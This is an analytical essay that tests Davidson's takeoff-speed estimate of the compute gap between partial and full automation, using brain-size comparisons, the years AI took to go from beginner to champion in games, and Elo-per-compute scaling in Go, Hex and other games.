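A human brain has about 100 times as many synapses as a rat's, or the equivalent of 1,000 times as many after an allowance for software. Under the Chinchilla rule, that difference implies a gap of 6 OOMs. The lifetime version instead multiplies the 1,000 by about 30, because Davidson counts a human childhood as about 30 times as long as a rat's, and this gives 4.5 OOMs. He gives the range as 4 to 6 OOMs.

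The relevant animal is the one closest to being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. An animal might be able to do work that it has no motive to do, so Davidson suggests asking whether it could do useful work if people controlled its desires from second to second, and whether it could if evolution had shaped its brain for that work. He thinks it is "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if selection had favoured this, but finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. His best guess from the animal evidence is about 3 OOMs, with 1 OOM also plausible.

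Natural selection doesn't make every brain as clever as its size allows. Shulman argues that intelligence is probably much less useful to animals without hands, or with a diet like a baleen whale's, than to people. A large-brained animal may therefore be bad at human work because its ancestors gained little from that kind of thinking. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in ability between humans and other animals is due to computing power.

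### Do larger brains get more training data?

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger is also trained on ten times as much data. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer of Davidson's draft asked what the equivalent would be for a brain. One candidate is the time a young animal spends learning. The reviewer compared the ages at which different species reach the same milestone in understanding that objects still exist when out of sight.

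| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Age at the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks |
| Monkey | 500 million to 3 billion | 1 to 2 months |
| Great apes other than humans | 7.5 to 9 billion | 5 months |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months |

The reviewer took this as surprisingly good evidence that species with more neurons learn for longer, roughly in proportion. The relationship in the table looks somewhat weaker. A human has about 65 times as many of these neurons as a cat but takes only about 17 times as long to reach the milestone. At that rate, a brain ten times larger would get about five times as much data and use about 50 times as much compute (1.7 OOMs instead of 2). Humans also take longer than other great apes, which casts some doubt on Davidson's assumption that chimpanzees and humans learn for equally long.

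The reviewer knew of no evidence that people with larger brains learn for longer, so he or she thought Davidson should halve his 2 OOMs. This seems right as a criticism of the calculation. The extra 4.5 points in the human data come from a larger brain with no extra experience, whereas a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule also uses compute to train on more data and should gain something from it. The 2-OOM version therefore includes the compute for the extra data but leaves out the resulting gain.

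However, Davidson notes that human brains may make better use of extra size than current training methods do. If making AI models larger helps little without more data, developers would have to increase both to match the improvement seen in people.

### Uneven strengths

Davidson's main reservation about all these comparisons is that AI, like a calculator, may be much better at some tasks than others. It could do 20% of the work while remaining far below an IQ of 45 at everything else. Under the Chinchilla rule, each tenfold reduction in the size of model needed for that first 20% would add 2 OOMs to the gap. Davidson thinks the human data suggest a gap of about 1 OOM, but he raises his best guess to 2 or 3 OOMs because of this problem.

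The reviewer illustrates the problem with a graph in which tasks further to the right require a higher IQ from a person, and tasks higher up are harder for machines relative to people. The brain-size calculation measures only horizontal distance, but AI also has to reach the tasks at the top. The reviewer would therefore use the IQ evidence only as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly a very loose one.

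The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. A chimpanzee's brain has a similar design to a human's, so the reviewer would expect an enlarged version to overtake people at nearly everything at about the same time, within roughly a doubling of size. AI has a different design and will probably become useful in many fields long before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer doesn't consider this conclusive, because strength in some areas can make up for weakness in others. For example, people run more slowly than cheetahs but have found other ways to travel faster.

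## How many years did AI take to go from beginner to champion in games?

Games provide more direct evidence than brain comparisons, which rely on several doubtful steps to convert differences between people into amounts of computation. Programs have played chess since the 1950s, and people recorded which players the programs could beat and when.

AI Impacts has collected most of the available crossing times, which are usually decades long. The table also includes a crossing time for poker from a follow-up project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

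| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, from a rating of 1300 | Elo 1300 | Elo 2800 | About 40 |
| Chess, from beginner level | Elo 800 (1957) | Above any human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Best player in the world (2017) | Over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Probably a beginner (1956) | Level with the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
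| StarCraft, a video game | Beats a new player (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
| Quiz questions (*Jeopardy!*) | Low champion level | Beats the best champion (2011) | 2 to 3 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below an expert (1996) | Expert (2016) | "Around ten", though the dates give 20 |

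Many of these numbers are less exact than they look.

### Choosing a beginner and a champion

Chess has the best records, but even its starting point is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program became the first to play complete games. The program's rating of 800 comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find where Moravec got the number. A second graph, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950. The estimate that AI took 40 years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800 comes from this second graph. Its author seems to have drawn it around 1993, so the last part was a forecast, though it turned out to be roughly right.

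Bernstein's program ran on a computer that executed 42,000 instructions per second, and it took eight minutes per move. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), programs couldn't beat human beginners until 1967, when MacHack appeared. MacHack still drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. Counting from 1967 shortens the time from beginner to champion by ten years. To measure from average players instead, who are rated about 1500, the count could start in 1984, when a chess computer with a 4 MHz chip reached 1631. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a program on an ordinary PC had passed human level by 2005, which makes the time from average player to champion 21 years.

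The end date is also debatable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. No human has ever had a rating that high. However, the association rates programs by playing them against each other, so its ratings may not be exactly comparable to human ones. Depending on the dates chosen, AI took between 13 years (1984 to 1997) and 49 years (1957 to 2006) to go from beginner to champion at chess. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting date.

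There is hardly any early data for Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 but doesn't know how well it played. Programs rarely entered human tournaments, so their early ratings are informed guesses, partly by David Fotland, who wrote one of the better programs. These ratings put programs above beginner level by 1987. If the 1968 program already played like a beginner, going from beginner to champion could have taken as long as 49 years.

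AI's rise from beginner to champion in Go ended in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Three games are a small sample, so Grace also considers a newer version, which DeepMind described in October and which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Under the Elo formula, the newer version would win more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version would win more than 11% of its games against him.

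Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television in 1956. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts infers that it played at beginner level, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw it. AI Impacts also quotes a history that describes the program as easily beating novices, which is better evidence. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew with cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who was far better than any other player. If the second-best player had been champion, AI might have reached champion level sooner.

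In StarCraft, players build and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020) dates the start to 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end is 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who ranked about thirteenth on that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa calls this superhuman in his summary table but only high professional level in his text. AlphaStar also played the sequel, *StarCraft II*, so the start and end come from two different games. How AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether the rules let a program give commands faster than human hands can.

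Poker's time from beginner to champion is long partly because it is measured to a program far better than the best people. That program, Cepheus (2015), played a version of the game with fixed bet sizes so well that nobody could expect to beat it. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, though it narrowly lost to two others. Measuring to Polaris instead would cut the time from 18 years to ten.

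### Shorter crossings outside board games

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them. In an annual contest based on it, programs had five guesses at the right label for each photograph, out of 1,000 possible labels. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates untrained human performance from a test of five people, who were AI Impacts researchers and their friends. Their median error rate was 19%. The upper mark for humans is an error rate of 5.1%, from the better of two people who had practised on hundreds of images. AlexNet, a neural network, reached 15.3% in 2012, and a later network reached 4.5% in 2015.

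Three years is very short compared with chess, but the human range is also small here, from an ordinary adult to someone with some practice, because nobody makes a career of labelling ImageNet photographs. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as *average* human performance and requires half that rate for superhuman performance, so by its definitions AI crossed the human range between 2013 and 2017. Researchers had also been working on image classification since at least 1998, and they took over 14 years to get programs to the level of an untrained person.

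In the medical case, the first program was already better than a beginner. Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Johnson found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that eye specialists catch 82% of cases on average and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy eyes. In 2016, Google's program caught 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy eyes. A 2007 system did worse than the 1996 program on both measures, but it was tested on different images, so it is hard to say how steadily the field advanced.

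In *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, but that covers only the top of the range from beginner. AI Impacts would be surprised if the full range took less than four times as long, and therefore suggests at least a decade. This is a guess by analogy with other games, so it isn't evidence that AI takes a long time to go from beginner to champion outside board games.

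### What goes into a year of progress

A year of chess research in 1965 and a year of Go research in 2015 involved very different amounts of computing, money and talent. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles records of the machines used for each generation of programs. The computing that chess programs used grew by about 38% a year (0.14 OOMs) from 1957 to 2019, while the computing that Go programs used has grown by 95% a year (0.29 OOMs) since 1990. At the chess rate, those 30 years of growth in computing for Go would have taken about 62 years.

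Some of this growth came from bigger budgets. The cost of chess machines peaked when IBM was trying to beat Kasparov, then fell afterwards. Deep Blue had 480 specialised processors, while the programs on the Swedish list ran on ordinary computers. Part of the nine years between Deep Blue's victory and Rybka's rating is therefore the time it took for a cheap machine to catch up with an expensive one. Spending on Go peaked first in 2008, when the developers of the program MoGo used supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo.

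Better algorithms also matter, but researchers disagree about how much. Thompson and colleagues found that computing accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. However, chess software improved over the same decades as chess hardware, so the correlation with computing will include some of the software's contribution. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tried to separate the two effects by playing an old version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, against a much newer one with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes only 30 to 50% of recent progress to computing. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program on a single 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level. If so, a PC on sale three years before Deep Blue won could have played at champion level with better software.

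Chess programs improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 was worth four years of normal progress. It came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a new version of Rybka at about the same time. Progress in Go was less steady near the top. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took about twenty. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) points out that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating the world's best in about six months. So most of the progress from beginner to champion can take decades, while the last part, from ordinary professional to champion, takes less than a year.

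### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index page last edited in 2022, links to only five measurements of how long AI took to cross the range of human ability, three of them for board games. The prompt behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was specifically about skills in which machines had already surpassed people.

Counting only the tasks where AI has already gone from beginner to champion leaves out the slowest ones. When AI Impacts wrote its overview, robots still handled objects only about as well as a clumsy human. One researcher it cites estimated that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years. Including tasks like this would make the typical time from beginner to champion look longer.

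Cases where AI crossed the human range very quickly may also be missing. AI Impacts mentions arithmetic as a case it hadn't investigated, and calculators probably spent little time at the level of a mediocre human. There are also few records where developers had no reason to test weak programs against weak players. Poker developers tested almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so it is hard to say when a program was as good as a novice.

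A task may also have a shorter crossing simply because researchers took it up later. Work on chess and draughts began when computers could barely run the programs, so those crossings include the slow early decades of computing. By the time ImageNet appeared in 2009, researchers had fast chips and a large body of work on neural networks. Some of these biases lengthen the estimated crossing time and others shorten it, and there are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

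### Decades of research and days of training

In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program that passed through most of the range of human skill in about a day and a half. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how the program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of strategy. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that in 2016 had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

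Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours, the champion program Elmo at shogi after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight. Earlier chess programs had taken about half a century to go from beginner to champion.

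One reason for the difference is that DeepMind did much of the work in parallel. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If each game lasted 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years.

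The training began only after people had worked out what to train. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that two changes made since AlphaGo Lee, a newer type of neural network and a single network in place of two, each added around 600 Elo points. In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) likewise attributed most of the improvement to the change of algorithm. A training curve leaves out the years it took researchers to find such ideas and chip makers to produce hardware on which the ideas would work.

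Calendar time is the better guide to how long governments and companies would have between weak and strong AI in a field, as long as developers still have to invent better methods and pay for more computing. Davidson's takeoff time is a duration of this kind. Training time is the better guide once a method works. For example, a developer who plans to stop and test a system when it reaches the level of a competent human needs to know how long it will stay at that level. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman shogi within a day, so daily checks could have missed that stage entirely.

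Whether development time or training time is the better guide to a new task depends on whether an existing method can learn it. If one can, as AlphaZero's could learn shogi, the decades that people spent on earlier shogi programs are a poor forecast. If the task needs a new method, the speed of AlphaZero's training doesn't indicate how long it will take to find one.

### Converting decades into today's years

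A forecaster who wants to use calendar time still has to adjust it, because computing now grows much faster than it did for most of the history of chess. The simplest adjustment has two steps. First, multiply the length of the crossing by the growth of computing at the time:

49 years × 0.14 OOMs a year = 6.9 OOMs

Then divide by the current rate for the leading language models, which is 0.7 OOMs a year, or about fivefold:

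6.9 OOMs ÷ 0.7 OOMs a year = 10 years

At the current growth rate, the 49 years from beginner to champion shrink to about ten. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a range of about nine to eleven years, a smaller uncertainty than those from other sources.

Training compute may not keep growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, because it can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 0.40 OOMs a year. At that rate, the same 6.9 OOMs would take 17 years.

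The calculation also leaves out software progress, both then and now. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that better algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Including them raises the chess crossing to between 10 and 14 effective OOMs. If computing accounts for only 30% of the progress, as in the lowest estimate from the Stockfish experiment, the total is 23 OOMs. Applying that estimate to the whole history of chess is questionable because the experiment covers only recent progress. Doing so also assumes that each OOM adds about the same number of rating points.

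Estimates of current software progress vary just as much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly that size, while Epoch AI's more recent essay on software gives a best guess of tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an *existing* level of ability falls, and matching a known result may be easier than reaching a new one.

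| Chess crossing | What is counted | OOMs crossed | OOMs a year today | Years today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2006 | Computing only | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 1957 to 2006 | Computing only, limited by chip supply | 6.9 | 0.4 | 17 |
| 1957 to 2006 | Software equal to hardware then, tenfold a year now | 14 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 1957 to 2006 | Computing 30% of progress then, software threefold a year now | 23 | 1.2 | 19 |
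| 1967 to 1997 | Computing 88% of progress then, software 60-fold a year now | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2 |

The results for chess alone range from 2 to 19 years. The last row combines the later beginner, MacHack, with the earlier champion, Deep Blue.

A deeper problem is that all five rows mix two kinds of computing. Thompson and colleagues measured the computing that chess programs used while *playing*, as positions examined per second. The current figures are for the computing that developers use to *train* a model before anyone runs it. Deep Blue got its strength mainly from searching through moves during the game, and the chess record doesn't show how much training would match an OOM of search.

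ImageNet avoids this problem because the programs that crossed its human range were trained neural networks. Epoch AI estimates that training compute across AI has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so three years of growth comes to 1.9 OOMs. At today's rate of 0.7 OOMs a year, that would take a little under three years. But the 4.4-fold figure is an average for the whole field, and ImageNet's human range runs only from an untrained person to a practised one. Before any allowance for software, the crossing is about 2 OOMs in ImageNet and about 7 in chess. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs for the gap lies between them, but the range is wide enough to include most other guesses too.

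## How much extra computing did the climb in Go and other games take?

The self-play method behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero offers a cleaner measurement than the history of chess, because researchers can plot a program's strength against the computing used to train it. Davidson used plots like this to estimate that about 1 OOM of computing separates a mediocre Go player from the best in the world. That is well below his best guess of 4 OOMs for the whole gap from partial to full automation.

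### Elo ratings

Under the Elo formula, each 400 points of lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Where draws are possible, the formula gives an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, or about 76 wins in 100 games if there are no draws.

The formula implies that a player with a 2,800-point lead is favored ten million to one, but nobody can play enough games to check that. Raters instead link weak players to strong ones through a chain of closer matches and add up the rating differences. This assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, by about as much as the ratings imply. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual counterexample, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

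### Davidson's calculation

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the best Go player in the world at about 3,800 Elo and an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points lower. From the curves in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper, he estimated that each doubling of training compute added roughly 300 to 700 points:

2,800 ÷ 700 = 4 doublings

2,800 ÷ 300 = 9 doublings

A doubling is 0.3 OOMs, so the climb takes between 1.2 and 2.8 OOMs, which he rounds to 1 to 3.

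Davidson then considers a later starting point, because he wants to estimate the gap for paid work, and intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play Go. He puts the weakest professionals at around 2,700 Elo and advanced amateurs at about 2,400. The 1,400-point climb from 2,400 to 3,800 takes two to five doublings of computing, which he gives as 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. He trusts the Go result more than his comparison of successive language models because it has a firmer link to human ability. He still treats it as an underestimate of the full gap, because Go is only one game.

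### Checking the 2,800 points

The distance between the amateur and the champion holds up well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how specially trained opponents can defeat leading Go programs, has an appendix on ratings that makes a rough check possible. Many amateurs have ratings from the European Go Federation, which look like Elo but follow a different formula:

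odds of winning = ((3300 − weaker rating) ÷ (3300 − stronger rating))⁷

The 100-point difference between players rated 1000 and 1100 equals about 54 Elo, while the difference between players rated 2600 and 2700 equals about 187. The gap between an amateur at 1000 and the top European professional, at 2830, is about 1,930 Elo. The world's top-ranked player was 866 Elo above that professional, so the total gap from the amateur to the world's top-ranked player is about 2,800 Elo.

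Placing programs on the human scale is harder. The same appendix estimates the strength of a copy of AlphaZero from its results against two weaker programs, GnuGo and Pachi, whose approximate human ranks are known. The results against GnuGo give 3,174 Elo, around 300th in the world. Those against Pachi give 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much Pachi searches, and the higher figure is close to the best human's rating. The spread of about 640 points corresponds to one or two doublings at Davidson's rates.

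AlphaGo Zero's own ratings are better tied to human play, because earlier versions of AlphaGo played professionals. AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, which suggests it was about 240 points stronger than he was. Ratings far above that level come entirely from programs playing each other. The ratings of early, weak versions also depend on long chains of matches, because the humans used for comparison were strong professionals rather than intermediate amateurs.

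### Points along one run

Davidson's other input, the gain per doubling, is less reliable. AlphaGo Zero's training curve follows a single program as it learns. According to Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero paper, the best version so far generated the training games, and a newly trained version replaced it if it won 55% of their matches, a lead of about 35 Elo points. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, contrasts this with AlphaZero, which updates its network continually. AlphaZero's published curves also show one continuing run per game.

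A point halfway along such a curve therefore shows a half-trained version of the final program, not the best program that DeepMind could have trained with half the computing. A smaller network usually does better on a small budget, because it takes less computing to run and the developer can train it on more games. The large network is weaker at first and then catches up, so its curve is steeper than the frontier, which is the line through the best program at each budget. After that, its curve flattens as the network approaches its maximum strength.

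Davidson needs the slope of the frontier, because developers who use more computing for training also choose a network to suit that budget. Using the steep part of a single run overstates the gain from each doubling of computing and so understates how much is needed to cross the human range.

AlphaGo Zero's results show how much the gain per doubling can change. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and reached about 4,500 Elo after 72, so that doubling of training time added at most about 760 points. Silver and colleagues put a later, longer training run at about 100 times the eight hours that AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee, or roughly a month. Thompson and colleagues list the final program at 5,135 Elo. Going from three days to a month is about three and a half doublings, so each one added only around 180 points, assuming that computing grew in proportion to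 time.

### Separate runs for each budget

The most careful measurement of a frontier comes from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other 1,024 games at a time, and used the strongest at each amount of computing to trace the frontier.

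Between random play and perfect play, this frontier rises by about 500 Elo per OOM, or 150 per doubling. Each individual run instead follows an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. At the frontier's rate, 2,800 points would take 5.6 OOMs and 1,400 would take 2.8, about twice the top of Davidson's ranges.

Jones explains the result with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computing as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, which is a lead of 120 Elo. That is fairly close to the 150 Elo in the data. The match might mean that a Hex program has a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to its computing, but Jones thinks it could be a coincidence.

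Each doubling of computing added the same amount of Elo on every board size. But each step up in board size added about 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play, and multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. So even if the gain per doubling is predictable, the total number of orders of magnitude of computing needed still depends on the task.

The slope can also be much lower in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They describe the frontier as a power law, with playing strength proportional to computing raised to some exponent. Elo is 400 times the logarithm of playing strength, so:

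Elo per OOM = 400 × exponent

The exponent was 0.55 for both Connect Four (1,326 trained programs) and Pentago (714 programs), which gives 220 Elo per OOM, or 66 per doubling. At that rate, a gain of 2,800 points would take nearly 13 OOMs.

Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from the Hex data and don't know why their own exponent is so much lower. The two studies used different games and networks. Jones made networks deeper and wider as computing budgets grew, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed and avoided tuning most settings. Poor settings could make extra computing less useful, so the 66 points per doubling may partly reflect the program rather than the game.

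They also found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had far smaller networks than would be best for the computing they used, according to the trend in Connect Four and Pentago. If that trend applies to Go, DeepMind's programs weren't on the frontier of playing strength for a given amount of computing. But applying it to Go means extrapolating a very long way from much simpler games.

### KataGo's run from amateur to superhuman

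KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives a better check on Davidson's estimate because it covers the relevant game and range of skill. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) describes a 19-day run that started from random play and moved through four network sizes, switching to each larger network once it had caught up with the smaller one. This keeps the program closer to the frontier than training one large network from the start. The computing figures below are based on the number of graphics processors (GPUs) generating games at each stage.

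| Days | GPU-days of self-play | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Rough strength | Elo per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur | |
| 1.75 | 28 | −850 | Strong professional | 350 |
| 7.5 | 164 | −329 | Superhuman | 200 |
| 19 | 440 | +76 | Superhuman | 285 |

ELF OpenGo, the zero point for these ratings, is Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. KataGo gained about 1,350 points with 37 times as much computing, or 260 points per doubling. Going from top amateur to superhuman took a little over one order of magnitude more computing, which supports Davidson's estimate for the shorter range. At the average rate, his 1,400 points would take 1.6 orders of magnitude. The full 2,800 would take 3.2 if the rate also holds below top-amateur level, which the table doesn't cover.

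Wu also ran shorter tests, each leaving out one of KataGo's improvements, which give a second estimate of the slope. Without global pooling, which helps the network take account of the whole board, the program was 176 points weaker after about two days. It had needed 1.6 times as much computing as the full version to reach that strength, so the full version was gaining about 260 points per doubling of computing. The same calculation for the other improvements gives between 165 and 265 points per doubling.

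Together, KataGo's improvements let it surpass ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with 74 for ELF, a reduction of about 50-fold. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, the AI researcher Eric Jang puts the reduction in computing for a strong Go program at 40-fold. Either figure is at least 1.6 OOMs. Better software therefore reduced the computing needed for superhuman Go by more than the 1 OOM that Davidson takes from Go as the extra training needed to get from top amateur to champion.

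The software also affects how much extra compute the climb takes. Three of the improvements, including global pooling, helped little in the early stages of Wu's tests and much more later. Such improvements reduce the compute needed for strong play much more than the compute needed for weak play, so fewer OOMs separate the two. Davidson avoids the ambiguity by measuring the gap with 2020 software, but the gap could be smaller or larger with different methods.

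It is also unclear how well KataGo's methods work in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of chess training on a small budget, uses several of them but warns that the best use of computing depends on the game. It may be better to finish more of the long games in Go and to search more positions in chess.

### Strength from search during play

A Go program's strength comes partly from training and partly from searching through possible continuations before each move, which uses computing every time it plays. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, the level of a professional but well below the champion. With search, the program was more than 2,000 points stronger. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives two of the original AlphaGo's networks about 2,200 and 2,400 Elo on their own, compared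 with just under 3,000 for the combined system.

KataGo plays better the more it searches. One version has an estimated rating of 2,738 without search, 3,063 when it tries eight continuations per move and about 4,500 when it tries 512. The same training run could therefore be said to produce a weak professional or a player far beyond any human, depending on how much the program searches. Davidson's range of 1 to 3 OOMs only makes sense if the amount of search is fixed.

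Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex on a 9×9 board. With ten times as much training, a program could search about 15 times less and play equally well. If the same trade-off held in Go, searching 512 continuations instead of one would replace about 2.3 OOMs of training, more than twice the figure Davidson takes from Go.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* applies this result, together with a second study, to general-purpose AI. It suggests that using ten times as much computing to answer a question often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in the first stage of training. If so, developers could cross part of the gap from partial to full automation by letting an AI think for longer, though they could then run fewer copies with the same computing.

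### Hardware and playing strength

The historical records that Thompson and colleagues collected also concern computing during play. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 Elo, based on 31 programs spanning 8 OOMs. In Go, it went with a gain of 246 Elo, based on 104 results spanning about 11 OOMs. Both come to just over 70 Elo per doubling. The engineers who planned Deep Blue used a similar rule of 200 Elo for every tenfold increase in speed.

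If each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, the 2,000 points between a chess beginner and the world champion correspond to about 8 orders of magnitude more computing, though better software probably accounts for part of the gain. The fit for Go is also loose, with a typical error of about 400 points.

Modern programs seem to gain more from search. An early KataGo network gains an estimated 834 points when it goes from searching 1,600 continuations per move to 80,000, according to the appendix on Go ratings. That is about 490 points per OOM, twice the historical rate in Go. Silver and colleagues likewise found that AlphaZero improved more with extra thinking time than Stockfish did at chess or Elmo at shogi.

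### How far the games agree

The table applies each rate to Davidson's two distances to compare the games on a common scale, but 2,800 points in Hex or Connect Four don't span the same range of human skill as in Go.

| Evidence | Kind of computing | Elo per doubling | OOMs for 2,800 Elo | OOMs for 1,400 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's reading | Training | 300–700 | 1.2–2.8 | 0.6–1.4 |
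| KataGo, 19-day run | Training | 260 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| KataGo, shorter tests | Training | 165–265 | 3.2–5.1 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Hex | Training | 150 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 66 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Chess, historical | Play | 73 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Go, historical | Play | 74 | 11.4 | 5.7 |

In each game, Elo rises by roughly the same amount each time computing is multiplied by a given factor, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. But the steepest slopes, which are Davidson's, are ten times as steep as the shallowest.

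Judging by KataGo, the climb from advanced amateur to champion in Go took about 1.5 to 2.5 OOMs, somewhat more than his 0.5 to 1.5, and the climb from intermediate amateur took 3 to 5. The correction would also matter for Redwood Research's estimate that an OOM is worth 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability, since that estimate also draws on AlphaGo Zero.

### Does the gain shrink near the top?

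In small games, extra computing eventually stops helping, because nobody can beat perfect play. Jones's frontier and the Connect Four frontier stay close to straight until the programs are nearly perfect, then flatten abruptly. Go programs are still a long way from that limit. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) puts even the strong networks of the time very far from perfect play and notes that developers stop training because of cost. So Go has no obvious ceiling just above the level of the human champion.

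KataGo's gains show no clear trend within and just beyond the human range, going from 350 points per doubling to 200 and back up to 285. The last figure is probably somewhat higher because Wu reduced the size of each adjustment to the network late in the run to get the most strength out of it. AlphaGo Zero's gains do fall sharply, to 180 points per doubling, but only after 4,500 Elo, well above any person's rating.

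A newer paper, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gave AlphaZero progressively larger training budgets on a smaller, 9×9 Go board. With 16 simulated continuations per move, progress slowed. The program's win rate rose from 57% to 80% at the first increase, then to 83%, 88%, 89% and 89%. The first increase added about 190 Elo points, and the other four together added about 120. With 64 continuations per move, the program started at only 15% but was still improving at the largest budget, where it won 72% of games. How soon the gains shrink therefore depends partly on how the developer divides computing between searching each move and playing more games.

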